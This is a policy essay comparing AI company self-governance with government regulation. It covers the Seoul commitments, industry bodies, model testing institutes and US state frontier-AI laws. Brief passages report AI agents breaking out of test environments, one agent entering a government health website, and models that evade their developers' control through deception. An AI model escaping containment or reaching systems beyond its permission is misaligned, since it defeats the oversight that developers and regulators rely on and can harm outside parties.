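# The role of large technology companies in setting AI safety norms, relative to governments

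## Companies, governments and the kinds of rule for advanced AI

A few companies build the world's most capable AI systems, and they have written many of the safety rules they follow in doing so. Governments have asked them for promises, set up institutes to test their models and, in the European Union and a few American states, passed laws. A safety norm is a shared expectation of how developers should handle risk, whether or not any law requires it. Disputes over such norms are about who decides what counts as safe enough and who can make a company comply, and these need not be the same party. For example, a company may set the level of danger at which it will withhold a model even though no outsider can enforce that limit, and a group of governments may agree on what counts as a severe risk without having any power to stop a release.

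### Frontier AI and the companies that build it

Frontier AI consists of general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. General-purpose models can perform many different tasks, unlike systems built for one, such as recommending videos. Because the definition is relative, the models it covers change from year to year.

Another definition is based on potential danger. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) reserved the term for highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks) that could pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples include a model that lets a non-expert design and synthesise a new biological weapon, and one that evades human control by deception. The definition says "could" because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly in a new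 model and go unnoticed, and they wanted rules that apply before anybody knows whether a model has them. They also singled these models out because it is hard to stop people from misusing a model after its release, and hard to stop its capabilities from spreading. They excluded narrow systems, even a dangerous one that searches for toxic compounds, because more targeted rules would suit it better. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use.

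Regulators have therefore turned to a measurable quantity, the amount of computation used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer takes on extra duties. A 2023 US executive order set the threshold for reporting to the government ten times higher, at 10^26, but President Donald Trump later revoked the order. Ansari argues in *Beyond Training* (2026) that both thresholds don't account for what happens after training. A developer can get more out of a smaller model by having it produce many answers or reason at greater length, so a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training in one design might take only 10^24 in another. He offers those numbers as a possibility, not a measurement, and would keep the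 thresholds as a first screen. Keeping them seems reasonable, but the choice of definition also determines which companies have duties at all. Australia's government, which announced plans for binding rules in November 2026, refers only to "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". It has yet to say which companies that covers, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the plan by the law firm Piper Alderman.

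Frontier developers, the companies that build frontier AI, are of two main types. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are established technology groups whose large businesses in search, software, cloud computing, retail or social media predate the current wave of AI and help pay for their work on it. OpenAI and Anthropic are specialised laboratories founded to work on AI. Other developers exist in China, Europe and the Middle East, but these six American companies appear most often in the history of safety promises.

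Money and computing power tie the two types of company together. A young laboratory can hardly build the data centres needed to train a frontier model alone, so the laboratories have bought computing from the established groups, and the groups have bought stakes in the laboratories. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and has supplied it with cloud computing. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and supplied it with chips and data centres, so Google is Anthropic's competitor, supplier and part-owner. Companies that sign the same safety commitment are therefore not always independent of one another.

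### A norm, a standard, a commitment and a law

Four kinds of rule could call for a developer to test, before releasing a model, whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

As a norm, the duty is an expectation that developers and governments share, and there is good evidence that this expectation exists. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, as the British government reported in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). A year later the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described an emerging consensus among companies on when a model's biological capabilities may call for further tests or stronger safeguards. A developer that ignored the expectation would surprise its peers but would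 not, for that reason alone, break any law.

A technical standard turns the expectation into a procedure. It would specify the tasks testers set, the tools the model may use and the results that should cause concern, so that laboratories testing different models could compare their findings. Some tests that such a standard could draw on already exist. The research group SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions with text and images that test whether a model can give practical help when virus experiments go wrong. Another group, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, arranged by the steps an attacker would have to take. A standard would still have to specify which tests to run and what score is too high. Even a complete standard binds nobody until a contract, a promise or a statute refers to it. Until then, a company could put all 322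 questions to its model and release it whatever the score.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no statute requires a company to make or keep. For example, a developer may promise to test a model, and perhaps to hold it back if the result is bad. Companies usually make such promises in a safety framework, a document that explains how they test for severe risks and what they do when they find them. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the framework requires added safeguards or a halt. Under a purely voluntary framework, the company chooses the threshold and may later move it.

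Under a law, a public authority can demand the test and punish a developer that skips it. Australia's plan is an example, although it is a proposal with no draft legislation or starting date. Frontier companies would have to identify and manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The plan would also require companies to maintain and publish safety frameworks, which developers had already promised to do at Seoul. A promised practice can therefore become law, and the people who shaped the promise have some influence on the law.

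### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

Self-governance means that companies write, apply and revise their own rules, alone or through an industry body. State regulation means that a public authority makes rules that bind everyone they cover and carry penalties. Co-regulation means that companies or private bodies write or check the detailed rules under a legal duty.

A recent plan shows how easily co-regulation can turn into self-governance. In September 2026 The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were preparing their own standards body, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the companies modelled the body on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage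 firms, and had first wanted federal oversight. That version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Without a federal overseer and a legal duty behind it, the body is a form of self-governance rather than co-regulation, even if its standards are identical. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the same report, says that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. All of this rests on unnamed sources, and the body's enforcement powers remain unclear.

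Some people inside the companies had doubted from early on that self-governance would be enough. The 24 contributors to the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. The paper describes self-regulation as an important first step but unlikely to give sufficient protection. It proposes that governments help to create a process for setting standards, a way to see what developers are doing, and a means of securing compliance, possibly through licences. A note in the paper says that a contributor's involvement does not mean their employer endorsed these views, so the paper is better evidence of what informed employees thought in 2023 than of what their companies wanted.

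### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by its member companies, is the main industry body in this field. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one from each company. Most run policy or responsible-AI teams, and none is a government official or independent researcher.

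The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page sets conditions for companies that want to join. A company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, publicly acknowledge that such models carry risks, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must support outside research and help to fund the Forum for at least three years. It must also have a safety review process that may lead it to delay or suspend a release, but the published criteria leave open when it should do so. They contain no common limit on danger and no penalty for a member that misjudges the danger of its own models.

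Much of the Frontier Model Forum's work is writing guidance. Its *Publications* list contains 18 issue briefs and five technical reports from October 2023 to July 2026, on subjects from red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) to the security of AI agents. A good share of them concern biology. One brief sorts the available safety tests by method and field. Another, from March 2025, divides test results into those that developers should publish, those that only trusted experts should see and those that should stay private, since a detailed account of what a model can do with a pathogen might help an attacker. The Forum also comments on government drafts, including guidance on misuse from NIST, the US standards agency, so officials receive the companies' shared view while they are still writing. The publications list alone does not show whether this is expert advice or the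 beginning of regulatory capture, in which rules are bent towards the industry's interest.

The Forum also now manages the AI Safety Fund, a 12-million-dollar programme funded by the Forum's founding companies and several philanthropic donors. The fund gave 4 million dollars to 12 recipients in its first round and more than 5.2 million to 11 in its second. Some of this money paid for the virology test. In March 2025 the Forum's members also signed an agreement to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, threats against them and worrying capabilities. The organisation is small, with operating revenue of 3 million dollars in its 2025 financial year, and its influence depends on its members' willingness to follow its recommendations.

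### From the first promises to the accord of 2026

In July 2023, President Joe Biden's White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. The Forum's founders announced it days later, on 26 July. That November, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where states and companies discussed the risks of frontier models. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks before the next meeting, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary at the time of the Seoul summit, said companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work on thresholds at which risks become severe.

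Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's survey of developments in September 2026, reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed cases in which AI agents had broken out of test environments, and that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government health website. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the development of frontier models, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. After OpenAI cancelled a release over safety concerns, President Trump called the laboratories' leaders to the White House, where six companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September.

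On 9 November 2026, France hosted the signing of another voluntary text. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces it with the names of nine governments and nine companies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies, so the list may have been changing. Neither count includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. The developers that signed promised to disclose known risks and keep the means to shut down their models, but the text sets no shared limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak. The day after the signing, Australia announced its plan for binding duties.

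Congress has moved more slowly. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (November 2026) reports that the Republican majorities of the previous two years focused on innovation and made no major push for safeguards. Democrats won both chambers that month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was still reworking the FRONTIER Act on 1 December. The new version would widen the duty to report safety incidents and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Her Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes.

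## What companies promised at the Seoul summit and why they were central to it

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a joint promise by 16 companies, on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The commitments consist of a preamble and eight numbered paragraphs. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in the AGORA policy database, reproduces the text and the list of signatories. Nine of the companies are based in the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven are Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China.

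Britain added four companies to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, days before the next summit opened in Paris, bringing the total to 20. They were the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai (MLex, 2025). The commitments apply only to frontier models, so a signatory whose models lag behind the best has little to do until it catches up, although it still promised to publish a safety framework.

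### The eight paragraphs

If a developer worries that its next model could help somebody shut down a power grid, under paragraph I it assesses that risk before releasing the model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should consider what the model can do, where people will use it, how well the safeguards work and the results of any outside tests. Under paragraph II, it sets a threshold at which the danger would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explains how it chose the threshold and gives examples of situations that would cross it. Paragraph III covers the safeguards, which might include training the model to refuse such requests and guarding its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that nobody can steal a copy and remove the refusals.

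The strongest promise, in Paragraph IV, is that a company will continue to develop or deploy a model only if it judges that the risk remaining after safeguards is below its threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguard can achieve that, it will not develop or deploy the model at all. Because only the remaining risk counts, a company may release a model that could explain how to attack a power grid, as long as it believes the model will refuse to do so and nobody can easily get round the refusal. Much therefore depends on how hard the company has tried to get round the refusal itself.

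The last four paragraphs deal with organisation and openness. Companies promise to keep investing in their ability to measure and reduce risk (V), to assign staff and resources to the work (VI), and to publish how they are carrying out the commitments (VII). They also promise to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public help to assess their risks and frameworks (VIII), which a company could do by stating that no outsiders take part.

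In the preamble the signatories also endorsed a list of current good practices. They promised to carry out red teaming, encourage outsiders to report flaws and help users recognise AI-made sound and images. Some items are very loose. For example, it would be hard to show that a company had broken its promise to build AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges.

### Who decides what

Companies make almost all the decisions. Each sets its own thresholds, runs its own assessments and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. Governments may give input on the thresholds "as appropriate", but companies need not accept it and no government has a veto. Tech Monitor reported that the signatories had not agreed on a common and precise definition of the thresholds. Thresholds will often be hard to compare across companies, because each company may base its own on what a model can do,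 an estimate of harm, the safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. The commitments call for thresholds clear enough for someone to check whether a model has crossed them, but don't specify who would check.

The companies also kept the right to change their approaches, which "may evolve" with the science, provided that they announce the changes and give their reasons. This is defensible because a test that detects danger in one generation of models may be useless for the next. But the clause also lets companies loosen their thresholds, so a company that openly weakens its framework has arguably kept its promise.

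Paragraph VII has a large exception. Companies may withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk, or would give away commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share more detail with "trusted actors" such as their home governments, again as appropriate. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, tried to work out what this would mean in practice. He proposed that, before a large training run, a developer should disclose items such as these:

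- when the run will start and finish, and how much computation it will use
- what kinds of data the model will learn from, including biological sequences
- how capable the company expects the model to be, and whether it will approach a risk threshold
- where the computers are and how the company protects them
- which internal and outside teams will test the model, and how many weeks they will have.

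An outsider could check some of these items against each other. For example, a developer that planned an enormous training run but predicted a modest model would face questions. Belfield thinks the reporting burden would be light, because companies already have this information. He accepts that dates, data and computing budgets would interest competitors, and he would give the most sensitive details only to governments. The commitments don't specifically require any of these items, so each company weighs for itself whether to disclose them.

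The commitments define a company's home government as the government of the country where the company is headquartered. By that definition, Britain, which co-hosted the summit, was not the home government of any signatory. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to a Californian company. Signatories could still choose to treat Britain as a trusted actor.

### Three other texts from the summit

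The summit produced three other main texts. States signed two of them, which the Australian government republished in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Companies signed the third, the *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), which is available from The World and Japan Database.

| Text | Date | Signatories | What they agreed about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | To publish frameworks with thresholds, and to withhold a model if the risk stays too high |
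| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU | To cooperate on safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | To work towards shared thresholds for severe risk |
| Seoul AI Business Pledge | 22 May 2024 | 14 companies, later 15 | To manage risks responsibly, with no thresholds |

In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders "note" the companies' commitments, but a few lines later they "welcome" an annexed statement on cooperation between their AI safety institutes. Diplomats choose such verbs carefully, and "note" is the weaker endorsement. The leaders took on no duty to supervise what the companies had promised.

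The next day, the ministers went further and recognised that it was their job to establish frameworks for managing the risks of frontier AI in their own countries. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society on thresholds for severe risk, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The companies had to publish their own thresholds by the same summit, so they could not wait for the governments' version.

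Eight companies signed both the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the Business Pledge: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and Samsung. Korean firms such as Kakao and SK Telecom also signed the pledge, as did American software companies such as Adobe and Salesforce. Cisco joined that August. Much of the pledge is about economic development, with promises to help start-ups, offer internships and build services for marginalised people, and it contains no promise to hold back a dangerous model.

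China did not sign on to either government text. The UK government says Chinese representatives attended the ministers' session in person, but China is not on the list of signatories, and The Independent reported that it did not sign. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), an explainer from a Washington think tank, adds that the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting. That explains its absence from the leaders' declaration.

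### Models, experts and missing laws

The most obvious reason the companies were central at Seoul is that they had the models and most of the people who understood them. Belfield recalls that, until shortly before he wrote, governments first learned of a powerful new model from its developer's blog post. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto, made a similar point in the hosts' announcement, the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). She said that the public and government leaders could not see enough to assess what frontier models could do.

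Even Britain's AI Safety Institute, which was supposed to correct this, grew out of a briefing from the industry, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In 2023 Sunak, then prime minister, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at Downing Street. They told him that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the institute, had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many have turned down packages worth millions of dollars from AI companies, so the government has to rely on their sense of public duty to hire them.

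Governments also had few laws to apply. After the Bletchley summit, Donelan, the UK technology secretary, told a committee chair not to expect an AI bill in that session, according to the UK Parliament transcript. She pointed instead to Britain's spending on AI safety and to the companies' agreement to let governments test models before release. The EU had passed its AI Act, but the duties on general-purpose models did not start until August 2025. The United States had only the reporting duty in the 2023 executive order.

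This gap was partly a choice. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, ministers planned to learn what advanced AI can do first, then use that knowledge to inform regulation. South Korea's science ministry defended an AI bill without penalties by arguing that too much regulation could hold back the industry. Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, disagrees with waiting. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*, he points out that governments legislated on medicines without waiting for an evidence base. They gave regulators the power to keep a drug off the market, and detailed standards followed from that.

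I find his comparison persuasive on one point at least. 

### Testing by permission

Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, depends on companies for the models it tests. A drug regulator can refuse to approve a medicine until the manufacturer hands over its data, but the institute has no such power.

The arrangement began in June 2023, when Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give his government "early or priority access" to their models. The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that nobody had made clear what the companies would share. At Bletchley that November, four major developers agreed to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given access for this testing, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul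 Summit*. The Center for AI Safety, an American research group, named the three as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which left Google DeepMind as the only one that had given access.

The AI Safety Institute gave a more positive account in May 2024, saying it had tested one frontier model before release and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. Both accounts may be true, since the tested model could have come from the one developer that cooperated. A committee of MPs sided with the critics. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee found the institute had been unable to test some developers' models and asked the next government to identify any company that had refused. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* discussed the problem under the heading "Testing without teeth".

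Access has improved since then. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that none remained at release. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from the public for fear of what it could do to computer networks. The British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it, and published its findings six days after the announcement. Companies have a reason to cooperate, because experts attack their safeguards and the companies can then repair them.

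But the companies still decide how far the cooperation goes. The New York Times reports that the institute receives no information about how developers train their leading models, which is much of what Belfield wanted them to disclose. The institute cannot require companies to provide a model, even though it has £360 million of public funding and about 100 employees, far more than its American counterpart, which was to receive about $10 million in 2026.

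In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated British regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and step in when it found harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that the AI institute should not become a regulator, because it would lose its standing as a trusted technical body. The two proposals are compatible, since one body could compel access while another ran the tests.

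### Promises that crossed borders

A company can apply one safety policy wherever it works, and 16 companies from six countries signed a single text in a day. Their governments would have needed much longer to agree on a common law. The best evidence for this explanation of the companies' central role is Zhipu, a Chinese company that accepted the commitments on 21 May. The Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement the next day, so the company text had a Chinese signatory while neither government text did.

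The commitments had limited reach in China. Zhipu promised to share sensitive details with trusted actors such as its home government in Beijing, so the summit's hosts had no assurance of seeing them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose free model triggered a fall in Nvidia's share price in early 2025, was not among the 20 signatories. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a safety framework when *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) appeared.

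### Frameworks ready to copy

Three of the original signatories already had detailed safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, lists these frameworks as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three companies named threats to watch for, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. They set capability thresholds, planned stronger security for models that approached them and described when they would halt. They also left themselves room to update their policies.

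Nearly all of this has a counterpart in the Seoul text. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, the commitments drew inspiration from the three companies' frameworks. Accounts differ on who wrote them. The British government said that it and South Korea had "secured" the commitments, while South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, described them as "established by global AI companies in collaboration with the governments". AGORA classifies the text as a private-sector company's proposal. None of these accounts shows who drafted which sentence, but the template clearly came from the industry.

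Signing required little new policy from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the 13 other original signatories now had nine months to write a kind of document that these competitors had designed. Their early work gave the three companies influence over the norm that did not depend on taking part in the negotiations. It also gave the hosts something they could use immediately, when no government had a worked-out threshold to offer instead.

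### What the companies and the hosts gained

The companies' statements in the UK government announcement show how they wanted the public to see them, though press statements are weak evidence of motive. Anthropic called itself a safety-focused organisation, and OpenAI pointed to its existing framework. Nick Clegg of Meta mentioned the company's new Llama 3 model. Peng Zhang, Zhipu's chief executive, spoke of responsibility alongside executives from much larger American companies.

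Some evidence also suggests that companies wanted reassurance about their rivals. A developer that spends months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a shared promise makes companies less afraid of this. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of Inflection AI, praised the hosts for "ensuring that developers globally implement the state of the art" in safety. But the promise offered little reassurance, because each company could choose a laxer threshold than its competitors and none faced a penalty for breaking its word.

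Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) write in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the summits strengthened the companies' internal safety teams. This is plausible, because an employee who wants to delay a release can cite a promise the company made in front of heads of government. Their memo drew on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits, and its authors include Google DeepMind staff, so they knew the process well but had a stake in it.

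South Korea and Britain, the hosts, needed the summit to succeed. In late April 2024 sceptics were predicting a diminished and largely irrelevant sequel to Bletchley, according to CSIS, and attendance did fall. The hosts had only six months between the two meetings, and a voluntary text suited that timetable because no parliament had to pass it. Sunak called it a "world first", and Donelan spoke of capitalising on "the Bletchley Effect".

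Governments often time announcements to coincide with summits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new international institutions, describes the summits as a "hook" for announcements and a place for companies and governments to reach agreements. The United States issued its executive order on AI just before the Bletchley summit. On the first day in Seoul, its commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, released a strategy for the American safety institute, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Velasco and colleagues see a weakness in the summits' reliance on each host's ability to organise quickly and win commitments. A host less interested in safety might not seek such commitments.

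### If states had had laws and testing capacity

Binding laws and well-equipped public laboratories would have given governments more leverage at Seoul. "At the moment, in a voluntary system, companies have all the leverage," Matt Davies told Computer Weekly, because they can walk away. A developer cannot walk away from a regulator that controls its access to the market. Governments could then have set the thresholds themselves and invited the companies to comment, rather than commenting on thresholds the companies had set.

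If regulators had set the terms, the companies would still have taken part. They build the models, run the first tests and employ many of the leading specialists, so any sensible regulator would want their evidence. Drug companies also contribute to the testing regime for medicines, but they do not set its rules. Regulators would probably also have borrowed from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but they could have changed whatever they found too weak.

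National laws would have been less effective across borders. A British inspector has no authority in a Beijing laboratory. A law can set conditions for foreign companies that sell in the country, but it cannot easily regulate a model that is never offered there. In those cases, governments would still have needed promises from companies or an agreement with China. The summit's hosts would have wanted something to announce in any case, though they might have announced joint inspections instead.

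A law would have given companies stronger reassurance about their rivals, because every developer would have faced the same minimum requirements and penalties. The lack of such laws, and of any power to demand access, therefore best explains why companies held the decisions. Governments would have wanted companies at Seoul under almost any arrangement because of their expertise and international reach. The evidence is too limited to rank these causes more precisely. Partial regulation alone would not have ended the companies' central role. The United States already required some reports from developers, and the EU had passed its AI Act, yet both signed a declaration that left the company commitments unchanged.

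### Those with little say, and the supporters' reply

Companies had good access to the summit. Business leaders from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and Samsung attended the leaders' session (Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, *President Yoon at Seoul AI Summit 2024*, 2024). Executives from OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined the ministers the next day (Philippine News Agency, *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI*).

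Six South Korean civil society groups protested the day before the summit opened. Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers, published their joint statement, *인공지능의 위험성으로부터 시민의 안전과 인권을 보호하기 위한 견고한 국제규범을 마련할 것을* (2024). The groups complained that the organisers had not invited critics of the government's AI policy and had published too little about who would take part. They wanted a forum open to all countries instead of "an elite club of a few developed countries", and rules that companies could not evade. Some civil society representatives attended, but Matt Davies saw the same shortage of trade unions and public-interest groups as at Bletchley.

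The criticism about smaller and poorer states is partly right. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Chile and the Philippines all signed the ministers' statement, so the group was broader on the second day than on the first. But none of the companies that signed the commitments is based in these countries. The provisions on home governments therefore give them no role, even though their people will use the models and suffer from any misuse.

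Velasco and colleagues recommend two tracks for future summits, which would make the division more formal. In the first, countries with advanced AI capabilities, major developers or relevant regulation would discuss the governance of the most advanced systems with the leading AI companies. In the second, a broader set of countries would discuss how AI can serve the public interest. Smaller meetings may reach agreement faster, but under this plan companies could take part in discussions of severe risks that excluded most governments.

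Supporters of the commitments mostly agreed that promises were not enough. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international report on AI safety, said in the summit announcement that the commitments "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". He still welcomed them as a step towards international governance, especially the promise to halt models that pose extreme risks. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said they helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected them to speed up shared standards and help the public judge individual companies.

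Their argument has some merit. A regulator that wants to require safety frameworks can start from documents companies have already written, and later laws did adopt some of the Seoul terms. Critics can also compare a company's conduct with its public promises.

Davies argues that if governments acquire powers only after the companies have settled the practice, they may inherit rules that industry has largely set and lack the leverage to reshape them. Some in industry preferred that governments wait. Jamie Moles of the cyber security firm ExtraHop was unimpressed by the commitments, but he trusted politicians even less and thought the technology should develop further before governments intervened. The Tony Blair Institute has since recommended that Britain base a narrow law on the developers' existing voluntary commitments. That would give the supporters the binding regulation they expected,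 and it would also make the companies' text the starting point for the law.

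## How company self-governance differs from state regulation

At the Seoul summit, developers promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks stayed above limits they had set themselves. California, New York and Illinois have since required such frameworks by law, and the European Union regulates the same models under different rules. Comparing the voluntary and binding versions of this duty can show what changes when a state takes it over.

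### Six points of comparison

Under self-governance, a company decides which dangers to test for and how much risk is acceptable. Under state regulation, a legislature or regulator makes these decisions, usually after hearing from the industry. Who decides matters most when scientific evidence can't settle the question. For example, testers may agree that a model gives a novice modest help with a pathogen but disagree about whether to release it. Whoever sets the threshold makes that decision for everyone the pathogen could infect.

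A company can avoid a voluntary commitment by not signing it, but a law applies to every company that meets its criteria. To avoid the law, a developer has to change its business, perhaps by training a smaller model or leaving the market.

A company's own staff check whether it has followed its rules, sometimes with help from outsiders it invites. A public authority can demand documents or an audit only if the legislature has given it that power. Some legislatures have not, so even under a new law, companies may still be the ones checking their own compliance.

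A company that breaks its own rule risks bad publicity and may lose staff or customers. If the rule is also a law, the state can fine the company and, under stricter laws, take its product off the market.

A company can rewrite its framework whenever its leaders agree. Amending a statute takes a majority in the legislature and usually a governor's signature. This makes it harder for a company to weaken the rule quickly, but it also makes the legislature's mistakes harder to correct.

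Company directors answer mainly to the company's owners, while legislators answer to voters. Some of the people at risk from AI belong to neither group. For example, someone in Nairobi may own no shares in a Californian developer and have no vote in California.

### One duty in five texts

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train, or begin to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting their affiliates, must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside testers and the security of its unreleased weights. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for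 the change.

A company breaks SB 53 by failing to publish or report what the law requires, by misleading people about catastrophic risk, or by departing from its own framework. Releasing a model that carries such a risk does not in itself break the law. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

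In their findings, the legislators credited the major developers with making frameworks an industry practice. But they judged that promises were not enough, because not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

New York took longer to finalize its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Legislators passed it in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December and signed negotiated amendments in March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), copies much of California's, including a finding that AI may help to forecast wildfires. But a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules and demand more reports. Large developers fund the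 office and must tell it who owns them before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The codified version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, into law on 7 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes it as the third state law to use the same template. Its main addition is a yearly outside audit, which has no counterpart in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a step from disclosure to independent verification.

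The Illinois auditor and the company must have no financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor may read the company's unredacted documents, but the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid copying. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Act entitles state officials only to the redacted copy, so they rely on the auditor to assess whatever the company has blacked out.

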